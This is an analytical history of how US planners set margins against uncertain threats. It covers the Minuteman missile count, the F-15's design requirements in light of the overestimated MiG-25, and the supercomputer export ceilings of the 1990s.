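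Three things influenced the choice of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the estimates of the Soviet force probably mattered least. They had created the pressure for a large programme, but the main estimate of the existing Soviet force fell by three quarters or more between June and September 1961, and the American plan did not shrink with it. This was defensible, because a silo ordered in 1961 would be in service for the rest of the decade, so the future Soviet force mattered more than the present one. In September the CIA and its partners still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and they thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Continuing their forecast at those rates gives between 375 and 575 launchers by mid-1966. In June the Air Force had forecast 1,450 for that date. The American figure was well above the first forecast and well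 below the second, so it does not appear to have been set by adding a standard margin to anyone's estimate.

The American force also did not need to match the Soviet one to do its job. McNamara's department defined its main task as "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union after absorbing a surprise attack. This depended on how many American warheads would survive the attack and reach their targets, and silos made missiles much more likely to survive. The June 1961 estimators had calculated that the Soviet Union would need several thousand launchers to be reasonably sure of severely damaging all the hardened sites that the United States planned for 1963 onward. An error of a few hundred in the estimate of Soviet missiles would therefore not have stopped a force in silos from doing its job.

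Damage calculations gave the United States a reason to stop adding missiles. By the later 1960s McNamara's department was publishing figures for how much destruction additional warheads would cause. The equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads, delivered on Soviet cities, would kill about 30% of the population and destroy about three quarters of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to about 39% and add almost nothing to the industrial damage. These figures were a strong argument against 10,000 missiles but a much weaker one for 1,000. They could have justified many fewer, because the United States was also acquiring 656 missiles on submarines, which the Soviet Union could not find, and had hundreds of heavy bombers.

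The choice of 1,000 missiles over 450 or 2,000 seems to have depended mainly on what McNamara could get past the Air Force and its supporters in Congress. Halberstam's story is a reported conversation, and McNamara may have been joking or simplifying, but it fits the rest of the record better than any calculation does.

### Planning for more than the forecast

McNamara explained his reasoning each year in long memoranda to the president. The Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a November draft, shows the method that officials came to call planning against a "greater-than-expected threat". It starts with the National Intelligence Estimates' forecast of 500 to 800 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1970, compared with 1,054 American launchers, and then turns to a threat worse than the one forecast.

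In the worse case, the Soviet Union might equip new ICBMs with several accurate warheads, each aimed at a different target, so that one missile could destroy more than one American silo. At the same time, it might build a reasonably good defence against ballistic missiles, which would stop many of the American warheads that survived. Either development would weaken American retaliation, and together they could undermine assured destruction. McNamara did not consider this case likely, but he included it because the Soviet Union had the technical ability to bring it about over the following ten years.

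The idea came from American laboratories. McNamara wrote that recent American progress had prompted the analysis, since the threat would arise if the Soviet Union duplicated it. This is a sensible way to find out what is physically possible, but a planner can learn little from it about what the rival intends. The intelligence agencies had once expected a Soviet missile defence system at Leningrad to be working by mid-1965. By November they thought the installations in the north-west might be meant mainly to defend against aircraft, and this later proved correct.

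McNamara kept his margin separate from the forecast, as the newsvendor rule requires. His memorandum showed the president both the forecast and a more severe threat, which it plainly described as unlikely. But the calculations also assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first, in a well-coordinated surprise attack, and would aim nearly all its available missiles at American forces. Each assumption is defensible alone, but together they made the memorandum more cautious than the stated margin suggests.

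McNamara also wrote in the memorandum that the United States could not state precisely how much destruction it had to be able to inflict, but that it must have this ability "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". Taken literally, this treats the harm from having too small a force as unlimited. The rule would then require a force large enough for the worst case that has any probability at all, and the size of the force would depend entirely on which cases the planner agreed to consider. In practice McNamara did limit spending. The armed services proposed programmes worth $50.5 billion for the five years from 1967, and he recommended $27.3 billion.

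McNamara dealt with the severe threat mostly by making sure he could respond in time if it appeared. He held the Minuteman force at 1,000 and replaced the older missiles with better versions. He continued developing Poseidon, a new submarine missile, at an expected total cost of about $1.1 billion. He also paid for work on decoys and other devices to help warheads get through a missile defence. He wanted to be able to deploy these after intelligence detected the Soviet Union building such a defence but before it was finished. In 1909 Britain had feared losing its ability to wait for a rival to start building and still finish first. McNamara was paying to keep that ability, which costs much less than building the whole force in advance if the rival never starts.

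But the approach could also worsen the rivalry. Putting several warheads on each missile is one way to overwhelm a missile defence, and the improved Minuteman was to carry several. This precaution against a Soviet defence would have looked to Moscow like a large increase in the number of warheads aimed at the Soviet Union.

### McNamara's confession and Wohlstetter's reply

McNamara explained the size of the American force in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but had the industry to build many more, though the United States had no evidence that the Soviets planned to do so. Because planners had to prepare for the worst plausible case, the United States had undertaken a major build-up as insurance. With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large a force.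 He attributed the decision to the lack of information and did not call it a mistake, but he thought it must have affected Soviet plans. He said that a build-up by either side, or even the possibility of one, led the other to react.

McNamara, who had set the margin, clearly explains here how a margin can defeat its own purpose, but he is a little too easy on himself. He had accurate information about the existing Soviet force by late September 1961, before Congress had funded most of the American missiles. He did not know Soviet plans for 1965 or 1970, and the June and September estimators suspected that the Soviet leaders had not settled them. His speech also omits Congress and the Air Force, which seem to have influenced the number of missiles at least as much as fear of a Soviet surge did. He was also announcing a small missile defence against China and arguing against a large one, so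 it helped him to stress that the Soviet Union would respond to whatever the United States built.

In a 1974 *Foreign Policy* article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Albert Wohlstetter attacked the general belief behind the speech, that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. As a RAND analyst in the 1950s, he had himself written the best-known warnings about the vulnerability of American bombers, and Kaplan argues that these relied on the same inflated estimates as the missile gap. Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, which defense secretaries had presented from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the actual number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end only nine times.

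The memorandum of November 1965 supports his claim. In it, the Defense Department estimated that the Soviet Union had 224 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1965 and forecast 420 to 476 for mid-1967. By October 1967 the department counted 720. Its forecast for mid-1970 was 500 to 800, but by then the Soviet Union had well over 1,000. McNamara wrote that present trends, economics and strategy did not appear to support a higher estimate. In the same document, he prepared for a technically advanced threat that he thought unlikely and underestimated the coming growth in the number of Soviet launchers.

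Wohlstetter's count of 51 forecasts should carry somewhat less weight than the number suggests, because many of them concerned the same few Soviet programmes in successive years. Every forecast that missed the Soviet decision to build the small SS-11 missile in large numbers, for example, would turn out too low. The forecasts are perhaps better evidence of a few large mistakes than of 51 separate ones. The mistakes were still clearly on the low side. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have helped to cause them, since agencies that had just overestimated the Soviet force by a factor of ten or more had reason to be wary of another high estimate.

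McNamara and Wohlstetter do not contradict each other on this narrow point. McNamara was talking about a decision made in 1961, after four years of overestimates, and Wohlstetter was talking about forecasts made from 1962 on. Low forecasts also would not prove that the United States built too few missiles. McNamara planned for a worse case than the forecasts, so he could have bought too many missiles even if the forecasts were too low.

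They do conflict on the larger story. If overestimates regularly drove the competition, the American forecasts of the 1960s should have been too high, but they were too low. If each side simply answered the other's launchers with more of its own, the United States should have kept building ICBMs when the Soviet Union began to catch up, but it stopped at 1,054. Wohlstetter is right on both points. However, counting launchers favours his argument, because the United States held their number steady while it prepared to put several warheads on many of its missiles. Worry about Soviet defences was one of its main reasons for adding warheads.

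Whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one is harder to decide. The estimators of 1961 could not predict its effect. In its dissent that June, the State Department thought that large numbers of American silos might lead the Soviet Union to build many more ICBMs, but gave at least an even chance that it would level off its ICBM force and spend the money on missile defences. The agencies also believed, before Kennedy had settled his programme, that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers in any case. McNamara's thousand missiles therefore cannot explain the first few hundred Soviet ones, but they more plausibly help explain why the Soviet Union went on to build more than a thousand.

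## The F-15 fighter and the overestimated MiG-25

While McNamara's department was deciding how many missiles to buy, the US Air Force was deciding how good its next fighter had to be. Its performance target combined a weight, a top speed and an ability to turn and accelerate. The result was the F-15, which first flew in 1972 and entered service in January 1976. The Air Force had asked for an agile new fighter two years before the Soviet Union put the MiG-25, a very large and very fast jet, on show. The popular account nevertheless holds that the F-15 was so capable and so expensive because the Air Force feared the MiG-25. MiGFlug's *MiG-25 Foxbat*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, calls the whole programme "a response to a phantom". The MiG-25 did turn out to be a much poorer fighter than many people had feared.

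### What the West could see

In July 1967 the Soviet Union held its first big air display in six years, at Domodedovo airport south of Moscow, and showed 12 new military aircraft. According to Drewes (1987), in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, two of them, the MiG-23 and the MiG-25, were clearly superior to any fighter the United States had in service or approved for development. Onlookers could see the two huge engines and large wings of the MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat.

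Speed and altitude records soon added to the MiG-25's reputation. A record from March 1965 was only about Mach 2.2 (2.2 times the speed of sound), which American fighters could already reach. But in October 1967 a prototype averaged about 2,980 kilometres an hour, or roughly Mach 2.8, around a closed course. In 1971 radar operators tracked a MiG-25 over the Sinai at about Mach 3.2, and in 1973 another prototype climbed above 36 kilometres.

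None of this showed how much the aircraft weighed, and a fighter's agility depends heavily on its weight. Wing loading is the weight that each square foot of wing carries, and a low wing loading lets a fighter turn more tightly. The thrust-to-weight ratio is the engines' push divided by the aircraft's weight, and a high ratio helps a fighter accelerate and climb. An analyst who misjudges the weight gets both ratios wrong.

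The MiG-25 needed its big wings to lift its weight, but they made it look like a superb dogfighter. It had about 660 square feet of wing and weighed about 81,000 pounds at takeoff, so its wing loading was about 123 pounds per square foot. That is close to the figure for the F-111, a heavy American fighter-bomber that nobody considered agile. *Mission Emphasis and the Determination of Needs for New Weapon Systems* (Gillespie, 2009) gives 78 for the nimble MiG-21 and 73 for the F-15. If the MiG-25 had been a light titanium aircraft weighing 50,000 pounds, an invented figure, its wing loading would have been about 76, close to that of both fighters.

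Senior officials were more careful in public than the popular account suggests. In 1968 General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, correctly described the MiG-25 as an interceptor with a speed of Mach 2.8. Robert Seamans, the Air Force secretary, later called it probably the best interceptor in production. Both men were right about its role. An interceptor has to climb quickly and shoot down bombers, so it has little need to turn well.

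### A requirement from 1965

The Air Force began planning its new fighter, the F-X, in 1965, largely because of Vietnam. That April, old MiGs shot down two American F-105s that were still carrying their bombs. According to Drewes, the Americans shot down 2.5 enemy aircraft for each loss over North Vietnam, compared with 12 in Korea.

Colonel Burns of Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, drafted the first formal requirement in May 1965. He asked for an aircraft about half the size of the F-111, with a top speed of Mach 2.5 and enough agility to beat any enemy in the air. He based the requirement on the views of a panel of experienced fighter pilots, without quantitative analysis. His idea was nearly lost in 1966, when aircraft companies produced about 500 outline designs and the Air Force engineers who assessed them still wanted a fighter that could also bomb. The resulting concept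 weighed over 60,000 pounds and closely resembled the F-111.

Major John Boyd, a fighter pilot with an engineering degree, supplied the analysis that Burns had lacked. His energy-maneuverability theory compares aircraft by the power they have left over for each pound of weight:

*P* = *V* (*T* − *D*) / *W*

Here *V* is speed, *T* is thrust, *D* is drag and *W* is weight. A pilot with more spare power than an opponent can climb away, accelerate, or hold a hard turn for longer without slowing down. Boyd calculated spare power for American and Soviet aircraft at every combination of speed and height. The results showed that designers had been giving up agility to gain top speed.

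Boyd joined a group under General Glenn Kent that compared designs weighing from 32,000 to 81,000 pounds. The group measured them against an invented opponent, a composite of what was known about Soviet aircraft and what might come next. McConnell eventually chose a 40,000-pound concept, cut its top speed from Mach 2.7 to Mach 2.3, and said he would remove from the Air Force anyone who tried to make it heavier.

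| Stage | Weight (pounds) | Top speed | Thrust-to-weight | Wing loading (pounds per square foot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 requirement | 30,000–35,000 | Mach 2.5 | "high" | – |
| 1966 industry studies | over 60,000 | Mach 2.7 | 0.75 | 110 |
| Spring 1967 design | 40,000 | – | 0.97 | 60–65, on Boyd's advice |
| *July 1967: Soviet air display* | | | | |
| February 1968 requirement | as small as possible | Mach 2.7 desired | 1.1 | – |
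| September 1968 requirement | 35,000–40,000 | Mach 2.3, with 2.7 desired | better than the future threat, possibly 1.3 | lower than the future threat, possibly 60–65 |
| F-15 as built | – | about Mach 2.5 | 1.12 | 73 |

The entries for 1966 and spring 1967 come partly from the Air Force's official history, which Acquisition Talk (2020) quotes. The formal proposal McConnell received in June 1967, weeks before the display, also specified 40,000 pounds.

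### What fear of the MiG-25 changed

The weight hardly changed after July 1967, but the thrust-to-weight target rose from 0.97 to 1.1 and then possibly to 1.3. This rise is the best evidence in the documents for the popular account. But Gillespie traces the 1.1 to Boyd's calculations and reads the 1.3 as a guess at some future Soviet fighter that the F-X would have to beat. The September 1968 paper set the MiG-21 and its successor as the aircraft to outperform in manoeuvrability, and included the MiG-25 only in a longer list of future threats. The F-15 as built reached neither a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.3 nor a wing loading of 65, but it was still far more agile than the MiG-25.

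Top speed is harder to reconcile with the popular account. If the Air Force had mainly wanted to beat the MiG-25, it would have asked for a faster aircraft. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most famous designer, warned Congress about the MiG-25 and proposed a fighter based on his own Mach 3 spy plane, the YF-12. The Air Force turned it down because it was extremely expensive and could barely manoeuvre. Mach 2.7 was still listed as a desirable speed in 1968, but that figure had already appeared in the 1966 studies. One American weapon was a direct response to the MiG-25, a 1,300-pound missile called Seek Bat that was meant to reach 80,000 feet, but it never entered service.

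The Air Force also changed how it described the fighter's job. In February 1968 McConnell told Congress that the F-X needed a substantial ability to attack ground targets. Six months later he told a Senate subcommittee that the arrival of the MiG-25 and the other Soviet designs made it necessary to build a fighter "optimized for the air-to-air role". The heads of the three fighter commands had already asked him for an F-X "optimized for the air-to-air mission" in February 1966. Gillespie attributes the change to fear among McConnell's officers that Congress would make them buy a Navy aircraft. A fighter with a single purpose was harder to merge with the Navy's, and it also let them present the MiG-25 as an immediate threat that such a fighter would counter.

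Outside advisers separately reached a similar view. In May 1967, two months before the display, the Pentagon asked a panel of scientists whether future fighters should rely on speed, agility or better missiles. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *Fighter Aircraft* (1968), drew on Korea and Vietnam to argue that close combat would continue. Pilots would often have to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, politicians might forbid attacks on enemy airfields, and many fights would begin with a surprise attack from behind. The report also warned that preparing for close combat could account for a large part of a new fighter's cost.

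The MiG-25 probably mattered most to the people who controlled funding. The House Appropriations Committee cited it as evidence that the United States had fallen behind, and Drewes doubts that the Pentagon's arguments over the F-X would have ended so soon without it. It may also have protected the F-15's large, expensive radar. Pierre Sprey, a Pentagon analyst, wanted a cheap fighter with no radar because he thought pilots would have to see their targets anyway. It was difficult to argue for such a fighter while a Mach 2.8 interceptor was in the news.

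Historians disagree about what deserves credit for the F-15. *Foxbat Foxbat!* (Farley, 2016) credits both the MiG-25 and the lessons of Vietnam. *Flying Camelot* (Hankins) emphasizes the campaign by Boyd and his allies and their nostalgia for dogfighting. According to Acquisition Talk, the F-15 would have been a completely different aircraft without the campaigners' persistence. The documents support crediting the campaigners more than the MiG-25, though Boyd gets slightly too much of the credit, since Burns had asked for a smaller and more agile fighter before Boyd's charts were well known.

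### Belenko's aircraft

On 6 September 1976 Lieutenant Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 from the Soviet Far East to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart. A declassified intelligence note at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976) describes round-the-clock work and plans for an engine test. It says some questions would stay open because nobody intended to do the necessary laboratory work before the aircraft was returned.

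According to Time's *Intelligence Bonanza or Bust*, the specialists decided that the MiG-25 was in many respects "a clinker", a crude early version of a design about 15 years old. Soviet engineers had designed it to shoot down the B-70, a Mach 3 American bomber that President Kennedy cancelled.

| | Estimates and fears before 1976 | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | Mach 2.8 (McConnell, 1968); over Mach 3 in the worst case | Mach 2.83; about Mach 3.2 at the cost of its engines |
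| Structure | titanium | mainly a nickel-steel alloy |
| Takeoff weight | light enough for a dogfighter | about 81,000 pounds |
| Agility | high, judging by the large wings | limited, especially at low altitude |
| Electronics | advanced | vacuum tubes |

The MiG-25's actual figures come from several later accounts. HistoryNet compares its weight with a wartime bomber's and notes that Soviet industry was short of titanium technology. The National Interest's *Russia's MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Made the U.S. Air Force 'Freak'* gives the top speed and says the combat radius was short. Belenko put the radius at about 300 kilometres. 19FortyFive reports the vacuum tubes and the engine damage.

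Analysts had good evidence of the MiG-25's speed and shape, and those who overestimated it went wrong by guessing its weight. HistoryNet is therefore only partly right to blame the same failure of surveillance that had produced the missile gap, since in 1960 analysts had almost no view of the missiles they were counting. Belenko arrived too late to affect the F-15's design, because the first squadrons were already flying it.

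### Was the margin worth paying for?

Gillespie counts 104 enemy aircraft shot down by the F-15s of all air forces, with no F-15s lost in air combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ascendent Eagle* (2013) credits the US Air Force's F-15C with 38 of them. A modernized version, the F-15EX, joined the American force in 2024, more than fifty years after the F-15's first flight. This record can make the Air Force's decision to set demanding requirements look right, regardless of what it believed about the MiG-25.

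That conclusion leaves out the price. In 1965 the Air Force had in mind 800 to 1,000 fighters at $1 million to $2 million each. By late 1968 its own offices had estimated $3.2 million and about $5 million. An officer then consulted Kelly Johnson, who worked out $7 million on a small piece of paper, including $3 million for two engines. At that price 800 aircraft would cost $5.6 billion, compared with $1.6 billion at $2 million each. Some of the increase had little to do with any Soviet aircraft. Burns had specified two engines because he believed twin-engined aircraft were always better, and Gillespie thinks one engine would probably have been enough.

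Setting the target high also led to problems with the engine, the F100. It performed outstandingly but stalled in flight and suffered turbine failures that engineers struggled to fix. The Air Force was unhappy enough with the manufacturer to reopen the competition, and in 1984 it split future orders between that company and a rival.

Cheaper fighter designs existed. Air Power Australia's *Profile F 15A D* describes a 33,000-pound design from Boyd's circle, whose advocates said it would turn 40% better and accelerate 90% better than the F-15. The Air Force rejected it, and the advocates never had to build it to those figures. There were also limits to how light a fighter could be. In a 1971 study of low-cost fighters for the Air Force, Convair found that none of its designs with a single small engine could fly the required mission. The small ones could not carry enough fuel, and the large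 ones did not have enough thrust.

The F-16 is the best test of the cheaper approach because the Air Force bought it. It grew out of the same campaign for a small, simple fighter, and it too proved versatile and served for decades. The F-15's long career can therefore justify at most its extra cost over something like the F-16. The F-15's combat record does not show whether that extra cost was worthwhile, because it also reflects better-trained pilots, better missiles and often weak opponents.

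The F-15's later usefulness was partly planned. In 1968 the officers promoting it argued that a fighter good enough for air combat would have the power and size to take on bombing later, as the F-15E did. They could not have foreseen the details, but they knowingly paid for room to grow. Some of the F-15's extra capability was also needed against later Soviet fighters. The Su-27, which entered service in the 1980s, was far more agile than the MiG-25. But its designers were largely trying to beat the F-15, so the F-15 had helped create part of the threat that made its extra capability useful.

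The Air Force's choice of an agile fighter was sound given what it knew in 1968. Even a small shortfall would have been serious, because a pilot in a slightly inferior aircraft may lose most of his fights. The MiG-21 and the results from Vietnam were reason enough to choose agility, even without the MiG-25. The Air Force was lucky that an exaggerated threat raised money for an aircraft it needed for other reasons. If it had tried to match the MiG-25, it might have bought Johnson's Mach 3 fighter, which would have been nearly useless in a dogfight, and had that fleet in service when Belenko landed.

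## Export ceilings for supercomputers in the 1990s

American export officials had to choose a threshold, whereas the Admiralty, McNamara and the US Air Force were all choosing targets. The officials wanted a ceiling on unlicensed sales that would deny powerful computers to certain countries, largely because such machines helped engineers design nuclear weapons and missiles. But they did not want American companies to lose sales of machines those countries could already build or buy elsewhere. The hidden figure was the speed of the best computer that a country such as China could obtain, which by the mid-1990s depended less on Chinese engineers than on American dealers.

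### From a list of machines to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main suppliers, agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest computers by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, without running a program, based chiefly on how quickly each processor carried out instructions and the length of the numbers it handled. The rating was easy to calculate, but it measured raw speed, not how well the machine did any particular job.

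The first ceiling was 195 MTOPS, and it soon became outdated. When Bill Clinton visited the Californian computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the ceiling because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The Commerce Department raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994.

From January 1996 the ceiling also depended on the buyer's country. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Exports to tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia and had a lower ceiling for military buyers than for civilians. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

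### The two bounds

The 1996 ceilings relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study started from three conditions that any such control must meet: some important military task must require a powerful computer, some country of concern must be able to carry out that task, and governments must be able to keep the computer from that country.

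These conditions set two bounds on the ceiling. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control. The upper bound is the lowest speed above that which an important military task requires. A ceiling below the lower bound tries to restrict computers that are already beyond control, and a ceiling above the upper bound allows the export of a military capability that the government could have protected.

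Goodman and colleagues set the lower bound by comparing the best computers that Russia, China and India had built with the best uncontrolled Western ones, and taking the faster. All three countries had tried to make up for weak chip industries by linking many modest processors. India's Param 8600 of 1992, which used imported processors, attracted much attention. But Western companies had since begun linking processors too, and their machines were faster. The lower bound therefore came from two American products, the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series.

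These machines were hard to control because buyers could expand a small one. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge computer for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A customer could usually buy the small version of a machine of this type, switch it off, insert more boards and switch it on again without telling the manufacturer. Dealers handled many of the sales, and owners resold machines after a few years. The manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly all the cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one held.

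Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale. This gave a lower bound of roughly 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They acknowledged that one year might be more accurate for some models, in which case the jump to 7,600 would come earlier.

For the upper bound, the study team asked scientists and engineers in American defence programmes for the slowest computer that could still do their job. They were used to asking for faster computers, so the question was unfamiliar, and their answers were partly subjective. In the three months or so it had for the whole study, the team reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications but could interview the people behind only a small fraction of them. The answers also reflected American practice. A Russian team might have managed with less, because scientists with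 poor computers sometimes find cleverer methods.

Many of the applications needed fewer than 1,000 MTOPS, and export controls could already no longer restrict them. These included designing a basic nuclear weapon and much codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls. Above the lower bound, one group of tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing underwater sound sensors and processing detailed radar images. Another group began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting.

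In 1995 the ceiling could therefore usefully be set between about 4,200 and 7,000. A ceiling near 4,200 would cover everything that could be controlled but would be out of date within about a year. A ceiling of 7,000 would give up control of very few additional military tasks and would last through 1996. A ceiling much above 7,000 would release the sensor and radar work all at once.

The newsvendor rule assumes that each extra unit of error does the same harm, but here the harm came in steps. Raising the ceiling from 5,000 to 6,900 did almost no harm to security, while raising it from 6,900 to 8,000 could do a lot. It therefore makes sense to set a ceiling just below a step, and knowing where the steps are matters more than knowing the exact ratio between the harms of setting it too high and too low. Goodman and colleagues suggested looking for a level below a cluster of military tasks and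 above a cluster of commercial sales, though they warned that there might not be one.

### When the bounds met

They forecast that the lower bound would pass 7,000 in 1997. Under their method, the government would then have to give up the sensor and radar work as lost and raise the ceiling towards the next group of tasks, at 10,000. They expected the lower bound to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, so that group would soon be lost too. New tasks might appear at higher levels, but if none did, no valid ceiling would exist and the government would have to question whether to keep the controls. They recommended a review at least every twelve months.

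The government waited three and a half years after January 1996 before raising the tier 3 ceilings again, then raised them four times in the next two and a half years.

| Date announced | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
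| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian ceiling of 1996 was at the top of the gap that the Stanford team had found, and the military ceiling of 2,000 MTOPS was well below the bottom. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, officials could not explain how they had arrived at 2,000. A low ceiling for military buyers may have been useful for triggering closer checks, but it worked only if the seller knew who the buyer was, and exporters now had to judge this for themselves. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. From February 1998, a new law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of every planned tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS and gave the government ten days to object. In July of that year,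 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export laws and was fined $8.5 million.

The 1999 ceilings drew on a second Stanford study. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military tasks used fast computers, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue successfully, and that hardware controls would seriously delay.

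By 2002 the upper bound, set by military uses, had little influence on the decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that computers at or below the new ceiling of 190,000 met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The Defense officials who prepared the justification told GAO that they had based the number on the market and the limits of control, not on military uses. That is defensible if a lower ceiling could not be enforced, since an unenforceable ceiling would not keep rivals from using the computers for military work. But it made the whole policy depend on one disputed estimate of what other countries could already get.

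### What counts as available

Under American export law, a product has "foreign availability" if controlled countries can get it without restriction from sources outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and quality to make the American controls ineffective. In 1998 GAO applied this test and found little foreign supply of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries. One German company had made several sales there. The Japanese and German governments both had their own export controls.

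Domestically built computers were no great threat either. American officials believed that China's computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and one official said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine, but the officials could not confirm this, and India had refused to let them test its computer.

Goodman and colleagues at Stanford had put the lower bound about twice as high because they were counting American machines that leaked out through dealers and second-hand sales, while GAO was counting what foreigners made and sold. Both counts could be right, so the dispute was over how much leakage there was. GAO objected that the study offered no real evidence of it. The Stanford team's estimate of how many installed machines would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and they never estimated what better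 tracking would cost. Government agencies also told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past its permitted speed.

The lack of reported leakage is weak evidence that little occurred, because American officials had little ability to check. China did not agree to let them check on exported computers until June 1998. Some exporters had listed resellers as the final users. Even a successful inspection confirmed only that the computer was where it should be, since inspectors could not easily tell how it was being used. In early 2002 more than 700 checks in China were still outstanding. GAO was right that the Stanford team had not proved its number, but GAO's own findings make substantial leakage quite plausible.

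GAO's other main criticism was that nobody had assessed what the buyers would do with the computers. The Stanford team had been asked to study this, but it described only American military uses, because the government did not systematically collect information about anyone else's. The Energy Department completed a study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the ceilings changed. The department concluded that fast computers would help China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. It also thought that India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, might now make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000.

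The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War idea that made little sense in global markets, and that computing power was secondary for many military tasks. GAO asked for the research behind the claim about military tasks and received none. The Defense Department said that it had assessed the threat in connection with the 1995 decision, and that the Stanford study was one of many sources. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials identified, and the Stanford study was the only one they cited consistently. A former Defense official told GAO that his department had done no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one.

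The evidence for the 2002 ceiling was weaker. A computer industry group asked for the change in August 2001. To justify it, the government predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others planned to make one in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

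The companies gained from a high estimate of what foreign rivals could supply, just as arms makers had gained from high estimates of German shipbuilding. The officials had also dropped the Stanford team's two-year delay, under which a server that first shipped in 2002 would become uncontrollable in about 2004. The new ceiling would therefore have been about two years early even if the Itanium machines had sold well.

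The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but said they did not affect the main conclusion that fast computers could no longer be controlled.

Both sides probably overstated the commercial stakes. In fiscal year 1995, under the old ceiling of 1,500 MTOPS, exporters filed 459 applications and the government refused one. In 2001 it received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. A low ceiling seems to have caused exporters paperwork and delay more often than lost sales. These figures leave out customers who went elsewhere to avoid the wait, and companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

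### Clusters and the failure of the unit

The State Department's main argument in 2002 was about clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together over a network. The parts were on sale everywhere, and by the mid-1990s the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. The 1995 study mentions workstations rated at 172 MTOPS each. Sixteen of them have a combined rating of about 2,750 MTOPS, above the 1996 ceiling for military buyers, though each one was far below it.

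Adding up the workstations' ratings is misleading, however, because a cluster's usefulness depends on the task. Some problems, such as analysing thousands of images, split into parts that the computers can solve separately. On many of these, a cluster of up to about 16 workstations could match a supercomputer. In weather forecasting, the computers must keep exchanging results, because the weather in one place affects the weather next to it. The networks of 1995 were ten to a hundred times worse at this than the connections inside a supercomputer, so a cluster's processors spent much of their time waiting.

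The MTOPS rating could not reflect this difference, and the official formula did not cover networked computers at all. No single MTOPS ceiling suited both the tasks that clusters could do and those that needed a single powerful machine. Raising the ceiling to match the combined speed of clusters would have released single machines that were far more useful than the clusters for weather forecasting or sonar, so Goodman and colleagues advised against using clusters to set the lower bound. But ignoring clusters meant controlling machines whose work a buyer could often do with cheap parts. Goodman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrolled computers.

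Clusters exposed a weakness that the rating already had for single machines. It ignored memory, physical size and how fast data moved in and out, and it reflected the links between processors only roughly. One type of supercomputer sustained only 40 to 50% of its top speed when processing radar images. Highly parallel machines reached about 10% of theirs when processing sound signals from a planned new towed sonar. Better software could also make up a difference of tens of per cent between two ratings, so the measure was too imprecise to justify a careful choice between 7,000 and 7,600.

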